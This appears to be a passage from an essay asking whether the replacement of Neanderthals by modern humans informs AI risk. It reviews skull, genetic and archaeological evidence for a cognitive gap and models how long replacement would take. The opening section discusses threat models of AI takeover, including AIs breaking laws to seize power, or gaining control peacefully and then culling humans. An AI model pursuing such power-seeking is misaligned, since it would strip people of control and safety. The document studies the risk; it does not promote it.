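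Barnett doubts there is a substantial chance that the Neanderthals would exterminate humanity, at least in the near to medium term. They could, but they probably wouldn't want to, even if their values differed substantially from those of modern humans. Barnett thinks anyone who predicts extinction in this scenario should give a specific and plausible explanation of why it would happen, and that it is reasonable to ask the same about AI.

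The thought experiment is reassuring because of what the revived Neanderthals would want, which is a different reason from the bold version's. Barnett doesn't claim that intelligence is a weak source of power. The Neanderthals have enough intelligence, strength and numbers to win, and Barnett says in the same discussion that AIs will eventually be able to defeat all of humanity combined. The argument also assumes that the Neanderthals have joined human society, where they would presumably have jobs, neighbours and legal rights to lose.

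Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replied that the comment Barnett was answering had been about taking over the world, not extinction. Greenblatt thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely, but that extinction is unlikely even if one happens. Barnett pointed out that the original question in that part of the discussion had been about extinction.

The thought experiment is much less reassuring about takeover. A smarter, stronger and more numerous population could end up owning most of the land and running most governments without killing anyone. Greenblatt would not much mind if the Neanderthals did this, but expects AIs that seize power to make worse use of it. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 25 percent, defining takeover as AIs breaking the law or subverting the normal ways power changes hands. Barnett thought "takeover" was too ambiguous,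 and asked whether it would cover Europe's position in the age of imperialism. Depending on the definition, Barnett considered an AI takeover either almost inevitable and not inherently bad, or bad but not particularly likely.

In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett argued that it would not be very bad in itself if AIs lawfully outcompeted people and accumulated almost all the wealth. But Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, worried that AIs that had gained control peacefully might decide humans were using too many resources, legally reduce their rights and then cull them, leaving a small population in something like a nature reserve. Barnett also suggested that humanity's best hope of long-run survival might be to merge with AIs, perhaps as the Neanderthals merged with modern humans. That would be a limited kind of survival, given how little Neanderthal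 DNA people carry today.

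## How evidence of a smaller gap affects the two arguments

If new research showed that Neanderthals and modern humans were even closer in mental ability than scholars had thought, people who worry about AI could find this alarming, because an even smaller advantage might have been enough to displace a whole population. Others could find it reassuring, because such a small advantage is less likely to have displaced anyone. Both reactions make sense, and the same person can have both.

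Schoenemann and colleagues draw only the second kind of conclusion. They think their brain study undermines the idea that cognitive limitations led to the Neanderthals' replacement. Other researchers have used evidence of a larger gap to support that idea. Scientific American describes a 2018 study suggesting that Neanderthals had, on average, a smaller cerebellum, a part of the brain that contributes to language processing and memory. The researchers reasoned that this difference might have given modern humans an advantage.

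If you want to use the Neanderthal case to think about AI, and not only to explain what happened to the Neanderthals, you also have to ask how large an effect a small cognitive gap would have had if it did cause their replacement.

### Combining the two effects

Let c be the probability that the cognitive gap caused the replacement, meaning that the Neanderthals would have survived as a distinct people without it. Let d1 be the probability that a far more capable AI could displace humanity if the gap did cause the replacement. Let d0 be the same probability if you set the Neanderthals aside and rely on everything else you know about AI. Your overall estimate is then:

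c·d1 + (1−c)·d0

This is an average of d1 and d0, weighted by how likely you think it is that the gap was the cause. All three concern what an AI could do, so the probability that an AI actually displaces humanity is lower.

Nobody knows the right values, and the numbers in this table are purely illustrative.

| Situation | c | d1 | d0 | Added by the Neanderthal case | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
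| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gap, c falls a lot | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Smaller gap, c falls a little | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Gap played no part | 0 | any | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the second and third rows, evidence of a smaller gap raises d1 from 0.5 to 0.8, because intelligence must be very powerful if such a small edge decided the outcome. The evidence also lowers c, and the estimate falls in one row and rises in the other only because c falls by different amounts.

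The formula can be rearranged as d0 + c × (d1 − d0), so the Neanderthal case adds c × (d1 − d0) to your prior estimate, d0. Here the smaller gap doubles d1 − d0, from 0.3 to 0.6, so the estimate rises if c stays above 0.3, half its original value, and falls if c drops below that.

If the gap keeps shrinking, the reassuring effect must eventually outweigh the alarming one, because d1 can't rise above 1 but c can fall to 0. If the two populations had equal minds, c must be 0, since a gap that didn't exist can't have caused anything. The most alarming discovery would be a tiny gap that had clearly decided the outcome.

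If you become certain that the second reading is right and intelligence played no part, your estimate loses the 0.18 that the Neanderthal case had added and returns to d0, which is 0.2 in this example. That 0.2 comes from reasons that have nothing to do with Neanderthals, such as how fast AI systems work and how easily people can copy them.

The Neanderthal case makes little difference to people who already expect AIs to become able to defeat humanity. Barnett expects this and presumably has a d0 close to 1. If d0 is 0.95, the case can add at most 0.05, so Barnett's doubts about the cognitive gap barely change the estimate. The case matters most to people who are undecided about whether greater intelligence would give AI that much power.

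The formula also relies on a simplification that favours the second reading, which is that the replacement has no bearing on AI unless a cognitive gap caused it. But if modern humans won through numbers and coordination, AI systems might have those advantages too. Suppose this possibility raises the probability in the second half of the formula from 0.2 to 0.4. The large fall in c, from 0.6 to 0.2, then slightly increases the estimate, from 0.46 to 0.48. Evidence against a cognitive advantage can therefore leave the worry about AI almost unchanged.

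### When one case supports a wider claim

In *Case Studies*, the political scientist Levy calls the step from a slight edge to a large one the "Sinatra inference", after the lyric "if I can make it there I can make it anywhere". A researcher tests a theory on a case where it seems least likely to hold. If the theory holds anyway, confidence in it should rise a lot, but if it fails, confidence should fall only a little because failure was expected.

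Bennett gives the example of anarchist groups in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*. If even they turned out to have hierarchies, we might conclude that hierarchy is common in all sorts of groups, but finding that they had none would teach us very little about armies or companies.

The theory that intelligence decides who wins is least likely to hold in a contest between nearly equal minds. Evidence that intelligence decided the contest between Neanderthals and modern humans would therefore strongly support the first reading, while evidence that it didn't would weaken the theory only a little. But it's hard to tell whether it did, because modern humans could have won for other reasons.

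Bennett thinks a single case best supports a theory when the theory weakly predicts one outcome, its rivals strongly predict the opposite, and the theory's prediction comes true. The replacement of Neanderthals would be such a case if modern humans had been slightly cleverer but fewer and worse equipped. But modern humans were probably far more numerous. Numbers and any mental edge would both have favoured them, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which one mattered.

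How far a result extends also depends on why it happened. Bennett imagines a voter who, by every standard theory, should have chosen candidate A but chose B because B was the voter's sister-in-law. That fully explains the vote but applies to almost no other voters. Darwin's study of a few bird species led to a theory that applies to all living things, because they all reproduce, vary and face selection. If modern humans won because they carried diseases to which Neanderthals had no resistance, the explanation is also narrow and has little bearing on AI. If they won because they were better at planning and inventing, the explanation might apply much more widely.

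The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes two tests for analogies proposed by the philosopher Paul Bartha. The first requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the features the two cases share and the result we want to predict. The second requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it. For the Neanderthal analogy, the first test corresponds to c, the confidence that intelligence and victory were connected, and the second to d1, which depends on whether that connection would also hold between AI and people.

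An analogy can become stronger when the two cases are less alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument that Mars might support life because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. Yet the argument works better for ancient Mars, because cold makes life harder. The first reading has the same structure. AI's advantage over us would be much larger than modern humans' advantage over Neanderthals, which strengthens the argument if intelligence helps its possessor win. We know independently that freezing is bad for life, but we don't have comparable knowledge that a mental edge helped modern humans against Neanderthals.

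Physicists face a similar problem with black holes, which theory predicts should give off radiation too weak to measure directly, so they have studied "dumb holes", flowing fluids that trap sound roughly as a black hole traps light. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (Nappo and Cangiotti, 2022) explains that one account of these experiments relies on a linking claim, that the effect doesn't depend on the fine physical details of each system. The less probable this claim was beforehand, the less the experiments can raise our confidence in the prediction about black holes. In the same way, a low c limits how much we can learn about AI from the Neanderthals, however high d1 is. Nappo and Cangiotti still think that such experiments can provide some evidence, though limited, and the Neanderthal case can also provide some when c is low.

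### Why a tiny gap is a poor test

Even if we learned for certain that the mental difference had no effect on the outcome, that would not necessarily mean that intelligence is a weak source of power, which is the claim in the bold version of the second reading.

If a drug trial compared a placebo with a fiftieth of the normal dose and both groups recovered at the same rate, the result wouldn't show that the drug is weak. Even a very good drug would probably do nothing at that dose.

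Drug regulators warn about this kind of mistake. The FDA, the US drug regulator, uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial without it provides no useful comparison. The FDA also advises researchers to check whether a treatment that seems less effective was given at too low a dose. ICH's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), an international guideline for drug companies, notes that doses too close together may all appear equivalent, and recommends testing as wide a range as is practical and safe. Comparing Neanderthals with Homo sapiens is like testing only two doses of intelligence, perhaps a seventh of a standard deviation apart.

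Bayes factors, which compare how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses, make the point more precise. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* uses them to separate two kinds of negative result in fertility trials. If the factor comparing "the treatment works" with "it doesn't" is below one third, the trial is evidence that the treatment has no effect. If the factor is close to 1, the trial provides little evidence either way.

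Suppose, again for illustration, that with a gap of 0.14 SD, modern humans had a 65 percent chance of replacing the Neanderthals if intelligence is a strong source of power, and 60 percent if it is a weak one. The Bayes factor is 65/60, or about 1.08, so the replacement is only very weak evidence that intelligence is a strong source of power. A contest with a very large gap could be much more informative. If the cleverer side had a 99 percent chance of winning under the first hypothesis and 60 percent under the second, its defeat would be 40 times as likely under the second.

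Because the contest between Neanderthals and Homo sapiens lasted for generations, it is a more sensitive test of small advantages than a single battle or hunt. But a slight advantage in health or fertility would have added up over that time just as a mental one would, so the length of the contest doesn't help us distinguish between the possible causes of the outcome.

The low-dose problem also affects the first reading. If a low-dose trial can't show that a drug is weak, it can't show that the drug is strong either. Comparing two similar doses also gives little evidence about whether the effect keeps growing at higher doses or levels off.

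### Four questions of fact

The disagreement between the two readings comes down to four questions:

1. **How large was the cognitive gap?** A smaller gap raises d1 and lowers c, so the answer can't settle the argument by itself. It also matters how certain the answer is, because a measured difference of almost zero and a lack of good measurements are very different things.
2. **Did modern humans need an advantage at all?** If neutral drift could have replaced the Neanderthals, there is less reason to think that any advantage was responsible, and c falls.
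3. **What kind of advantage was it?** Better individual minds would support the first reading directly. Larger numbers, wider networks or more shared knowledge would lower c, but they might still be a warning about AI systems that have the same strengths.
4. **Does a result at a small gap extend to a large one?** If it doesn't, d1 is no higher than d0, and the Neanderthals add nothing to the estimate even if intelligence did decide their fate.

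The second and third questions together determine c. If you think there is a 60 percent chance that modern humans needed an advantage, and a 50 percent chance that it was a mental one if they did, then c is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. In the worked example, evidence of a smaller gap leaves the estimate unchanged when c is 0.3. If either probability is slightly higher, the same evidence is a reason to worry more about AI.

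## How large the cognitive difference was

Researchers can't test Neanderthals' intelligence directly, so they estimate it from the insides of their skulls, their DNA and the things they made. The most precise estimate, a cognitive difference of 0.14 SD or less, comes from skulls. It covers only the part of the gap that would show up in the sizes of brain regions, and those sizes predict ability very weakly in living people, so the whole gap could be larger.

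### What a skull preserves

Brain tissue rarely fossilizes, and the anthropologist John Hawks notes in *Many people have a little Neandertal in the brain. Does it matter?* that no one has found any from a Neanderthal. Researchers rely on endocasts, which are physical or digital casts of the inside of the skull. Goldfield explains in *The Neanderthal Brain* that the brain and the bone around it grow so closely together that the brain leaves an imprint on the skull. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026), a study of another extinct human species, calls endocasts the most direct evidence about extinct brains.

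An endocast is good evidence of a brain's size and also records its outer shape. Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours, but their braincases were long and low, while those of living people are rounder. Fisher and Gunz (2018), in *Frequently asked questions*, write that the rounder shape might reflect a change in how the brain is organized, but that the change itself remains hard to identify without fossil brain tissue.

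Hawks doubts that the shape matters much. Living people's braincases also vary in shape, and this variation doesn't correlate with the internal brain features that neuroscientists have connected to behaviour. The round shape also seems to have evolved within the last 100,000 years. Homo sapiens skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, lack it.

A Neanderthal boy from El Sidrón in Spain died at about eight, when his braincase had reached 87 percent of the average adult male volume. Goldfield gives nearly 95 percent for a modern child of that age and infers that Neanderthal brains grew more slowly. Specialists still argue about the growth pattern, and slow growth wouldn't show how well the adult brain worked.

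### The 2018 study of the cerebellum

Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, tried to infer the interior of the brain from its surface. They averaged brain scans of 1,185 living people to make a standard brain and labelled its regions. For each fossil skull, they calculated how the space around the standard brain would have to stretch or shrink to fit the skull, and then deformed the standard brain in the same way. This let them estimate the volume of each region of that individual's brain.

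They did this for four Neanderthals and four early modern humans, whose skulls ranged from about 135,000 to 32,000 years old. The main difference was in the cerebellum, at the back and base of the brain. Its average volume was about 150 cubic centimetres in both groups, but in Neanderthals it was 12.7 percent of the volume of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, compared with 13.5 percent in the early modern humans and 13.6 percent in living people. Ogihara said in Scientific American's *Human Brain Gain* that the team had expected a difference in the frontal lobe but found none.

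Kochiyama and colleagues then looked at 1,095 living people who had taken mental tests. People with a larger cerebellum for their head size did slightly better on tests of attention, mental flexibility, language and memory, but not significantly better on processing speed. The researchers suggested that a smaller cerebellum had limited Neanderthals' ability to adapt by inventing things.

That conclusion depends on a very weak correlation. The strongest link, between cerebellar size and scores for attention and inhibition, has a t-statistic of 4.27 with 1,090 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a correlation of 4.27/√(4.27² + 1,090), or about 0.13. Squaring it shows that cerebellar size accounts for about 1.6 percent of the variation in scores.

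The two groups also overlap. Ratios calculated from the published volumes show that a Neanderthal, Amud 1 from Israel, had the largest relative cerebellum of all eight skulls, at 14.0 percent. La Ferrassie 1, a French Neanderthal, also had a higher ratio than the modern human from Cro-Magnon. The low Neanderthal average comes mainly from the other two Neanderthal skulls. The damaged base of one was reconstructed using the shape of the other, which came from Forbes' Quarry in Gibraltar. Because the cerebellum sits just above the base of the skull, the measurements from these two skulls are not fully independent.

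Emiliano Bruner, who studies fossil brains, raised a deeper problem. Reconstructing a Neanderthal brain by deforming a modern one may miss anything that changed after the two lineages separated. Kochiyama and colleagues responded by testing the method on chimpanzees and bonobos, which diverged 1.5 to 2.1 million years ago, much earlier than Neanderthals and modern humans did. They reconstructed each species' brains from the other's, and the surfaces were off by only about 2 millimetres on average. This supports the method's accuracy for the brain's outer shape, but less so for the regions inside, which could differ in size or wiring without changing the surface.

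The psychologist Robin Dunbar thought the study gave the cerebellum too direct a role in higher thought, since it mostly coordinates the work of other brain regions. But he considered that coordination crucial, and thought that if it worked less well in Neanderthals, their weaker social and cultural abilities might explain their extinction.

Treating a smaller share of the brain as a deficit is also problematic, because if one region takes up a smaller share, something else must take up a larger one. In Neanderthals it was partly the occipital region, which processes vision. Anyone who counts a relatively small cerebellum against Neanderthals should presumably count a relatively large visual area in their favour. National Geographic made a related objection to an earlier attempt to infer weak social abilities from Neanderthal anatomy. Studies of brain injury show that the brain can produce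 the same behaviour through several neural routes, so a differently arranged brain need not be less able.

### The 2026 comparison with living people

Schoenemann and colleagues tested how unusual the Neanderthal differences were by estimating regional brain volumes in two groups of living people, one Chinese and one American, with the same kind of deformation mapping. In 9 of 13 regions, they found a larger difference between these two groups than the one reported between Neanderthals and the modern humans of their time.

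They then posed a dilemma, quoted in ScienceAlert's *Brain Scans Reveal a Surprise About Neanderthal Intelligence*. If differences of this size mattered for Neanderthal cognition and evolution, then the differences between living populations must matter too. Researchers generally don't think living populations differ mentally in ways that matter for evolution, so they have no good grounds for saying that Neanderthals differed from us in such ways.

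This is a strong argument against inferring a weaker mind from the volumes of brain regions, but it doesn't show that the two minds were equal. If anatomical differences of this size don't predict the abilities of living populations, they can't show whether Neanderthals were our equals either. In four regions, the living groups did not differ more than Neanderthals and Homo sapiens did, and one important difference could outweigh nine trivial ones. Live Science reports that one of the largest Neanderthal differences was in a measure that correlates with attention and inhibition, which would suggest slightly weaker self-control and planning.

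Press accounts disagree about how many people were in the study. Live Science gives 100 Han Chinese and 100 Americans of European ancestry, while GB News' *Cavemen who died 40,000 years ago were just as smart as humans* reports 200 people of European descent. The discrepancy matters little, because the eight fossils add much more uncertainty. The standard error of the difference between two group averages is 0.10 to 0.14 SD with 100 or 200 people in each group, but about 0.7 SD with four skulls in each. Errors that large would tend to make the Neanderthal differences look bigger than they were, which strengthens the 9-in-13 result. Bruner's objection raises the opposite possibility, since deforming a modern brain could make a Neanderthal one look too modern.

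The 2018 figures allow a rough check on Schoenemann and colleagues' ceiling of 0.14 SD. The early modern humans' average cerebellum ratio was 0.008 higher than the Neanderthals', and the standard deviation among living people is 0.005, so the anatomical gap was large, about 1.6 SD. But the ratio's correlation with test scores is only 0.13, so the predicted difference in attention and inhibition is about 0.2 SD (1.6 × 0.13), or three points on an IQ-type scale.

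This is slightly above the 0.14 SD ceiling, but the calculation is cruder and uses the strongest correlation in the 2018 study. Any such figure is also uncertain because, with only four skulls from each group, the anatomical gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 3 SD. The predicted cognitive difference would then be between almost zero and about 0.4 SD. Even that range assumes that cerebellar size had the same weak connection to ability in Neanderthals as it does in people today.

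The larger uncertainty is about everything that region sizes don't capture. If cerebellum size accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in a test score among living people, more than 98 percent comes from other things, such as the rest of the brain, upbringing and luck on the day. Neanderthals could have differed from modern humans in some of these without any effect on the skull. Hawks suspects that any real differences were in such internal details, though he bets that they were smaller than many scientists once imagined. Someone making the second argument about AI should therefore not treat 0.14 SD as the largest gap the evidence allows.

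Schoenemann seems to accept most of this. In Scientific American, he called deformation mapping "possibly the best we'll get" unless someone discovers a preserved Neanderthal brain, and described the results as provisional. He told Live Science that the correlations between brain anatomy and cognition are "very weak". He concludes that any cognitive difference would have been very small, but weak correlations mean only that an anatomical difference predicts very little about cognition.

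### What 0.14 standard deviations would look like

The earlier figure, that a random modern human would outscore a random Neanderthal 54 times in 100, assumes that modern humans averaged 0.14 SD higher and that both groups' scores followed bell curves with the same spread. The difference between the two scores then also follows a bell curve, with an average of 0.14 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because both scores vary. Zero is about 0.1 standard deviations (0.14/1.41) below that average, so the modern human scores higher about 54 percent of the time.

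With a gap of 0.14 standard deviations, about 44 percent of Neanderthals would have scored above the average modern human. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so the same gap in height would be about one centimetre, too small to notice by looking at two crowds.

The gap matters more among people with exceptional ability. This table shows how many people per 100,000 would exceed each level, measured in standard deviations above the Neanderthal average.

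| Level | Neanderthals | Modern humans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | 15,866 | 19,489 | 1.2 |
| +2 SD | 2,275 | 3,144 | 1.4 |
| +3 SD | 135 | 212 | 1.6 |
| +4 SD | 3 | 6 | 1.8 |

If a few brilliant people made most of the inventions, a tiny difference in average ability might have had a noticeable effect, but the number of such people would have been small in either species. Scientific American's *How Neandertal DNA May Affect the Way We Think* says that the Neanderthal population may have fallen to as few as 5,000. About 7 of them would have been above +3 SD, compared with about 11 in a modern human population of the same size. Having ten times as many people would have had a much larger effect.

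The ratios are also sensitive to the assumption that both groups' scores varied equally. If modern humans' scores had varied 5 percent more than Neanderthals', the ratio at +3 SD would rise from 1.6 to 2.4. Nobody knows how widely Neanderthals varied, and four skulls are too few to estimate it.

### What the genes show

Researchers have sequenced Neanderthal genomes and can compare them with ours letter by letter, but it is hard to know what each difference does, so DNA may not be a better guide than bone.

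The best-known candidate for a genetic difference in brainpower is TKTL1, a gene whose modern human form produces more neurons. In almost everyone alive today, its protein differs from the Neanderthal version by a single amino acid. Critics led by Herai pointed out that a small percentage of living people carry the older version and show no obvious effects. Pinson, Maricic and colleagues (2023) replied in *Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"* that this was already known. They maintained that the change increases neuron production in the developing brain, and said that whether this affects the adult brain is a separate question.

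Both sides can be right. The living carriers are good evidence that the older version doesn't cause a severe disability on its own, but their lack of obvious symptoms is only weak evidence against a small effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 SD by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to test about 800 carriers and 800 other people. The skull evidence is also inconclusive. Kochiyama and colleagues found no difference in the size of the frontal lobes, where TKTL1 should have had its main effect, but a brain could have more neurons without being larger.

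The evidence for an earlier candidate, FOXP2, is weaker. Geneticists identified the gene through a family with a language disorder, and it became widely known as the "language gene". Hawks explains that some living people have the same FOXP2 coding sequence as Neanderthals, so the gene worked much the same way in both. The surrounding region of the genome contains unusually little Neanderthal DNA, which suggests that something there was harmful after the populations interbred, but natural selection may have been acting on a neighbouring gene. Hawks also stresses that hundreds of genes influence most behavioural traits, each by a small amount, so a search for one decisive gene is unlikely to succeed.

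Laboratories have also put Neanderthal versions of genes into living human cells. One of these genes, NOVA1, differs between the two populations by a single pair of DNA letters. Knowable Magazine's *New finds about Neanderthal brains and behavior* reports that in one such experiment, cells with the Neanderthal version grew into tiny brain-like clusters shaped like popcorn, while those with the modern version grew into more spherical ones. This shows that a small genetic change can alter how neural tissue develops. But researchers can't test planning in a cluster of cells, and Goldfield cautions that the NOVA1 work can't yet show how Neanderthal brains functioned.

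The DNA that living people inherited from Neanderthals allows a more direct test, because we can observe its effects in whole human beings. A 2017 study of 146 people found one Neanderthal region of the genome that seemed to affect brain form, but a later study of more than 4,000 people did not replicate the finding. The larger study did find a few other Neanderthal variants associated with slightly less globular brains.

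Hawks concludes that a Neanderthal-like brain shape can't have been very harmful, because these variants have persisted for more than a thousand generations. This reasoning works against large harms but not small ones. A variant that reduced its carriers' reproduction by 1 percent per generation would have fallen to less than one ten-thousandth of its original frequency after a thousand generations. If the reduction were only 0.01 percent, the variant would have lost about a tenth of its frequency. The surviving variants are also a biased sample, because natural selection removed many of the worst ones soon after the interbreeding.

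In modern humans, Neanderthal DNA is scarce around many genes active in the brain. IFLScience's *Neanderthal DNA Continues To Shape Our Brains And Influence Our Mental Health* describes a preprint in which researchers conclude that most Neanderthal variants affecting brain form were harmful to modern humans. This is probably the best genetic evidence that the two brains differed in ways that mattered. But a variant that worked well in Neanderthals can be harmful in modern humans because it works badly with their other genes. Neanderthals' small population would also have let harmful mutations build up throughout the genome, with no special effect on intelligence.

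A finding from November 2026 shows how hard it is to infer what a brain was like from genes. *A Gene Variant Inherited From Neanderthals Might Affect Modern Humans' Brain Size* (Hashemi, 2026) reports that about 20 percent of people with European ancestry carry at least one copy of a Neanderthal variant associated with a smaller occipital lobe and a lower risk of schizophrenia. Yet Neanderthals had larger occipital lobes than we do (National Geographic, *The Surprising Upside of Having a Little Neanderthal DNA*, 2026), so inferring their anatomy from this variant would get the direction wrong. We should expect inferring their intelligence from genes to be at least as hard, since nobody can measure intelligence in a fossil.

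Other recent genetic work supports the view that Neanderthals and Homo sapiens were cognitively similar. Smithsonian Magazine mentions an April 2026 study suggesting that Neanderthals had the genetic basis for complex language. This does not prove that they spoke, but it makes it harder to argue that they lacked grammar.

### Tools, ornaments and the pace of invention

Unlike skulls and genes, artefacts record what people did. *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) reviewed eleven explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Besides the claims about language, weapons, traps, diet and social networks that Peeters and Zwart mention, it covered innovation, hunting, initial population size, and hafting, the skill of fixing stone points to handles. The other two were a cold climate and the eruption of the Toba volcano about 75,000 years ago.

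Villa and Roebroeks compared Neanderthals with modern humans who lived in Africa and southwest Asia between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. They found no adequate archaeological support for any of the explanations. Neanderthals used mineral pigments, made pitch, collected eagle claws and produced specialized bone tools. They hunted large game successfully in many environments and also ate birds, rabbits, aquatic foods and plants. Some researchers had treated the bedding at Sibudu, a South African site, as a sign of modern behaviour. But great apes also build beds, and several Neanderthal camps had separate areas for different tasks.

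In some cases, Villa and Roebroeks found only that evidence was missing. They allow that modern humans may have had spear-throwers or bows when they met Neanderthals armed with hand-thrown spears, but they saw no solid archaeological evidence for it. Their conclusion is also limited to "archaeologically visible domains", and storytelling, teaching and long-range planning may leave nothing to dig up.

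The same limitation makes it risky to infer limited cognition from simple tools. Wood, feathers and hide usually rot, and people with rich symbolic lives may own few objects that last. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) re-examines this inference in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, using evidence from the belongings of present-day hunter-gatherers.

The pace of innovation may be the most intuitive evidence for a mental gap. On the usual account, Neanderthals made the same tools for 100,000 years or more, while modern humans in South Africa had two inventive toolmaking traditions, the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort, that each lasted less than 10,000 years. But newer dates from Diepkloof, a South African rock shelter, suggest that the Howiesons Poort lasted there from about 105,000 to 52,500 years ago. That is longer than the Quina Mousterian, a Neanderthal tradition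 in southwestern France that lasted roughly 33,000 years. Dates from other sites suggest that the Howiesons Poort lasted only a few thousand years, so the contrast may still hold.

Modern humans did not farm until roughly 12,000 years ago or write until roughly 5,000 years ago, and researchers don't attribute either development to a sudden improvement in the brain. So the fact that Neanderthals never farmed or wrote, which some people cite as a sign of a large cognitive gap, is weak evidence for one.

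The Upper Palaeolithic, the period after about 45,000 years ago when modern humans in Europe made elaborate tools, body ornaments and cave art, is harder to interpret. Villa and Roebroeks leave out anything younger than 40,000 years to avoid confusing mental differences with later cultural progress. This is reasonable, but it excludes most of the period in which modern humans look most impressive. The archaeologist Richard Klein thinks that modern behaviour appeared late and abruptly. If a late change in the brain caused it, comparing Neanderthals with much earlier modern humans would miss the difference. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in 2000 that the components of modern behaviour had accumulated gradually in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, a pattern better explained by growing knowledge than by a sudden mental improvement.

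The skulls don't clearly support either side. The globular braincase is recent enough that the brain could have changed late. But modern humans at Qafzeh and Skhul in Israel already had the relatively large cerebellum roughly 100,000 years ago, long before the cave paintings.

The Châtelperronian, a toolmaking tradition in France and Spain from about 45,000 to 40,000 years ago, is the nearest thing to a direct test of the cognitive gap. Many archaeologists attribute it to Neanderthals, and it includes blades, bone tools and ornaments. Some think Neanderthals invented these things, some think they copied them from modern humans, and others think the ornaments came from modern human layers that got mixed with Neanderthal remains. Even copying would count against a large mental gap, because people have to understand a technique to reproduce it. But Neanderthals might have copied the ornaments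 without giving them the same meaning. The archaeologist April Nowell is open to the idea that they thought differently about art.

More recent discoveries have mostly moved the estimate towards equality. Smithsonian Magazine mentions a Neanderthal "fat factory", where they extracted grease from animal bones, and ScienceAlert lists tailored clothing, antibacterial medicines and abstract art. These finds can't be used to calculate an effect size, but they make it very unlikely that Neanderthals lacked an ability such as speaking in sentences or planning ahead, since that should have made the two archaeological records look different long before modern humans reached Europe in large numbers. A difference of a few tenths of a standard deviation remains possible, because archaeologists probably couldn't detect a gap that small between two groups of living people by digging up their campsites.

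## Whether Homo sapiens needed an advantage to replace Neanderthals

A mental difference too small for archaeologists to detect could still have helped decide which population survived if its effects added up over many generations, as Ogihara suggested in Scientific American. Schoenemann and colleagues doubt there was enough time. In a passage that Live Science quotes, they point out that Neanderthals disappeared fairly quickly after modern humans arrived, and say it is unclear whether such small differences contributed meaningfully to this.

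### How long a small advantage takes

With a selective advantage of s, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals grows by a factor of (1 + s) each generation. Suppose modern humans start as 1 percent of the combined population and end as 99 percent. The ratio then rises from 1/99 to 99, which is a 9,801-fold increase, and the number of generations this takes is

t = ln(9,801) / ln(1 + s)

With an advantage of 1 percent, Homo sapiens would take about 920 generations to replace Neanderthals, or 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. With an advantage of 5 percent, it would take about 190 generations, or 4,700 years.

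*Neanderthals Didn't Go Extinct Because Of Their Intelligence* (Taub, 2026) puts the overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans in Europe at 2,600 to 5,400 years. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, 2018) gives the same range and credits it to a 2014 dating study led by Tom Higham. That is 104 to 216 generations, and replacement with a 1 percent advantage would have taken at least four times as long. To replace Neanderthals within the overlap, modern humans would have needed an advantage of 4.3 to 9.2 percent.

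The answer changes a lot with the starting point, however.

| Modern humans' share of the population | Generations at s = 1% | Generations at s = 5% | s needed in 5,400 years | s needed in 2,600 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 99% | 924 | 188 | 4.3% | 9.2% |
| From 10% to 90% | 442 | 90 | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| From 91% to 99% | 230 | 47 | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The middle row may be the fairest comparison with the archaeological record, because a population that is only a few percent of the total leaves few sites to find. The bottom row starts from Harris and Nielsen's estimate of ten modern humans for every Neanderthal.

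We don't know from this how much a mental edge of 0.14 SD helped modern humans, but we can calculate how much it would have had to help if it supplied their whole advantage. If the benefit rises linearly with ability, going from 1 to 99 percent of the population in 5,400 years implies that a group one full SD (15 IQ points) ahead would outgrow its rival by about 31 percent per generation, which is hard to believe. If modern humans already outnumbered Neanderthals ten to one at the start, the figure is about 8 percent, which is much easier to believe. But then modern humans had mostly won already, and something else has to explain why there were so many of them.

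Schoenemann and colleagues' objection is therefore strong against the claim that a tiny cognitive advantage alone explains the replacement, but much weaker against Ogihara's position that the advantage was one cause alongside interbreeding. The objection also depends on the gap being 0.14 standard deviations. If the gap was 0.4, near the top of the range that the 2018 skull measurements allow, the 31 percent figure falls to about 11 percent.

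The length of the overlap is uncertain too. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi et al.) uses the genomes of 59 ancient and 275 living people to estimate that interbreeding lasted about 6,000 years. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) includes the Levant (the eastern Mediterranean coast) as well as Europe and estimates an overlap of 10,000 to 15,000 years. Over 12,000 years, an advantage of 1.9 percent is enough for Homo sapiens to go from 1 to 99 percent of the population.

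Taub says that a few thousand years is too little time for one population to eliminate another without a significant advantage. If so, the short overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans suggests that modern humans had a large advantage of some kind, though not a mental one.

Harris and Nielsen's work suggests that inbreeding may have given modern humans an advantage by making Neanderthals less fit. If Neanderthals were 40 percent less fit and this translated directly into population growth, modern humans would have gone from 1 to 99 percent of the combined population in 18 generations, or about 450 years. The real process took far longer, so the effect on growth must have been much smaller. But even a fraction of it would have been enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals without any advantage in intelligence.

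### Models in which modern humans have an advantage

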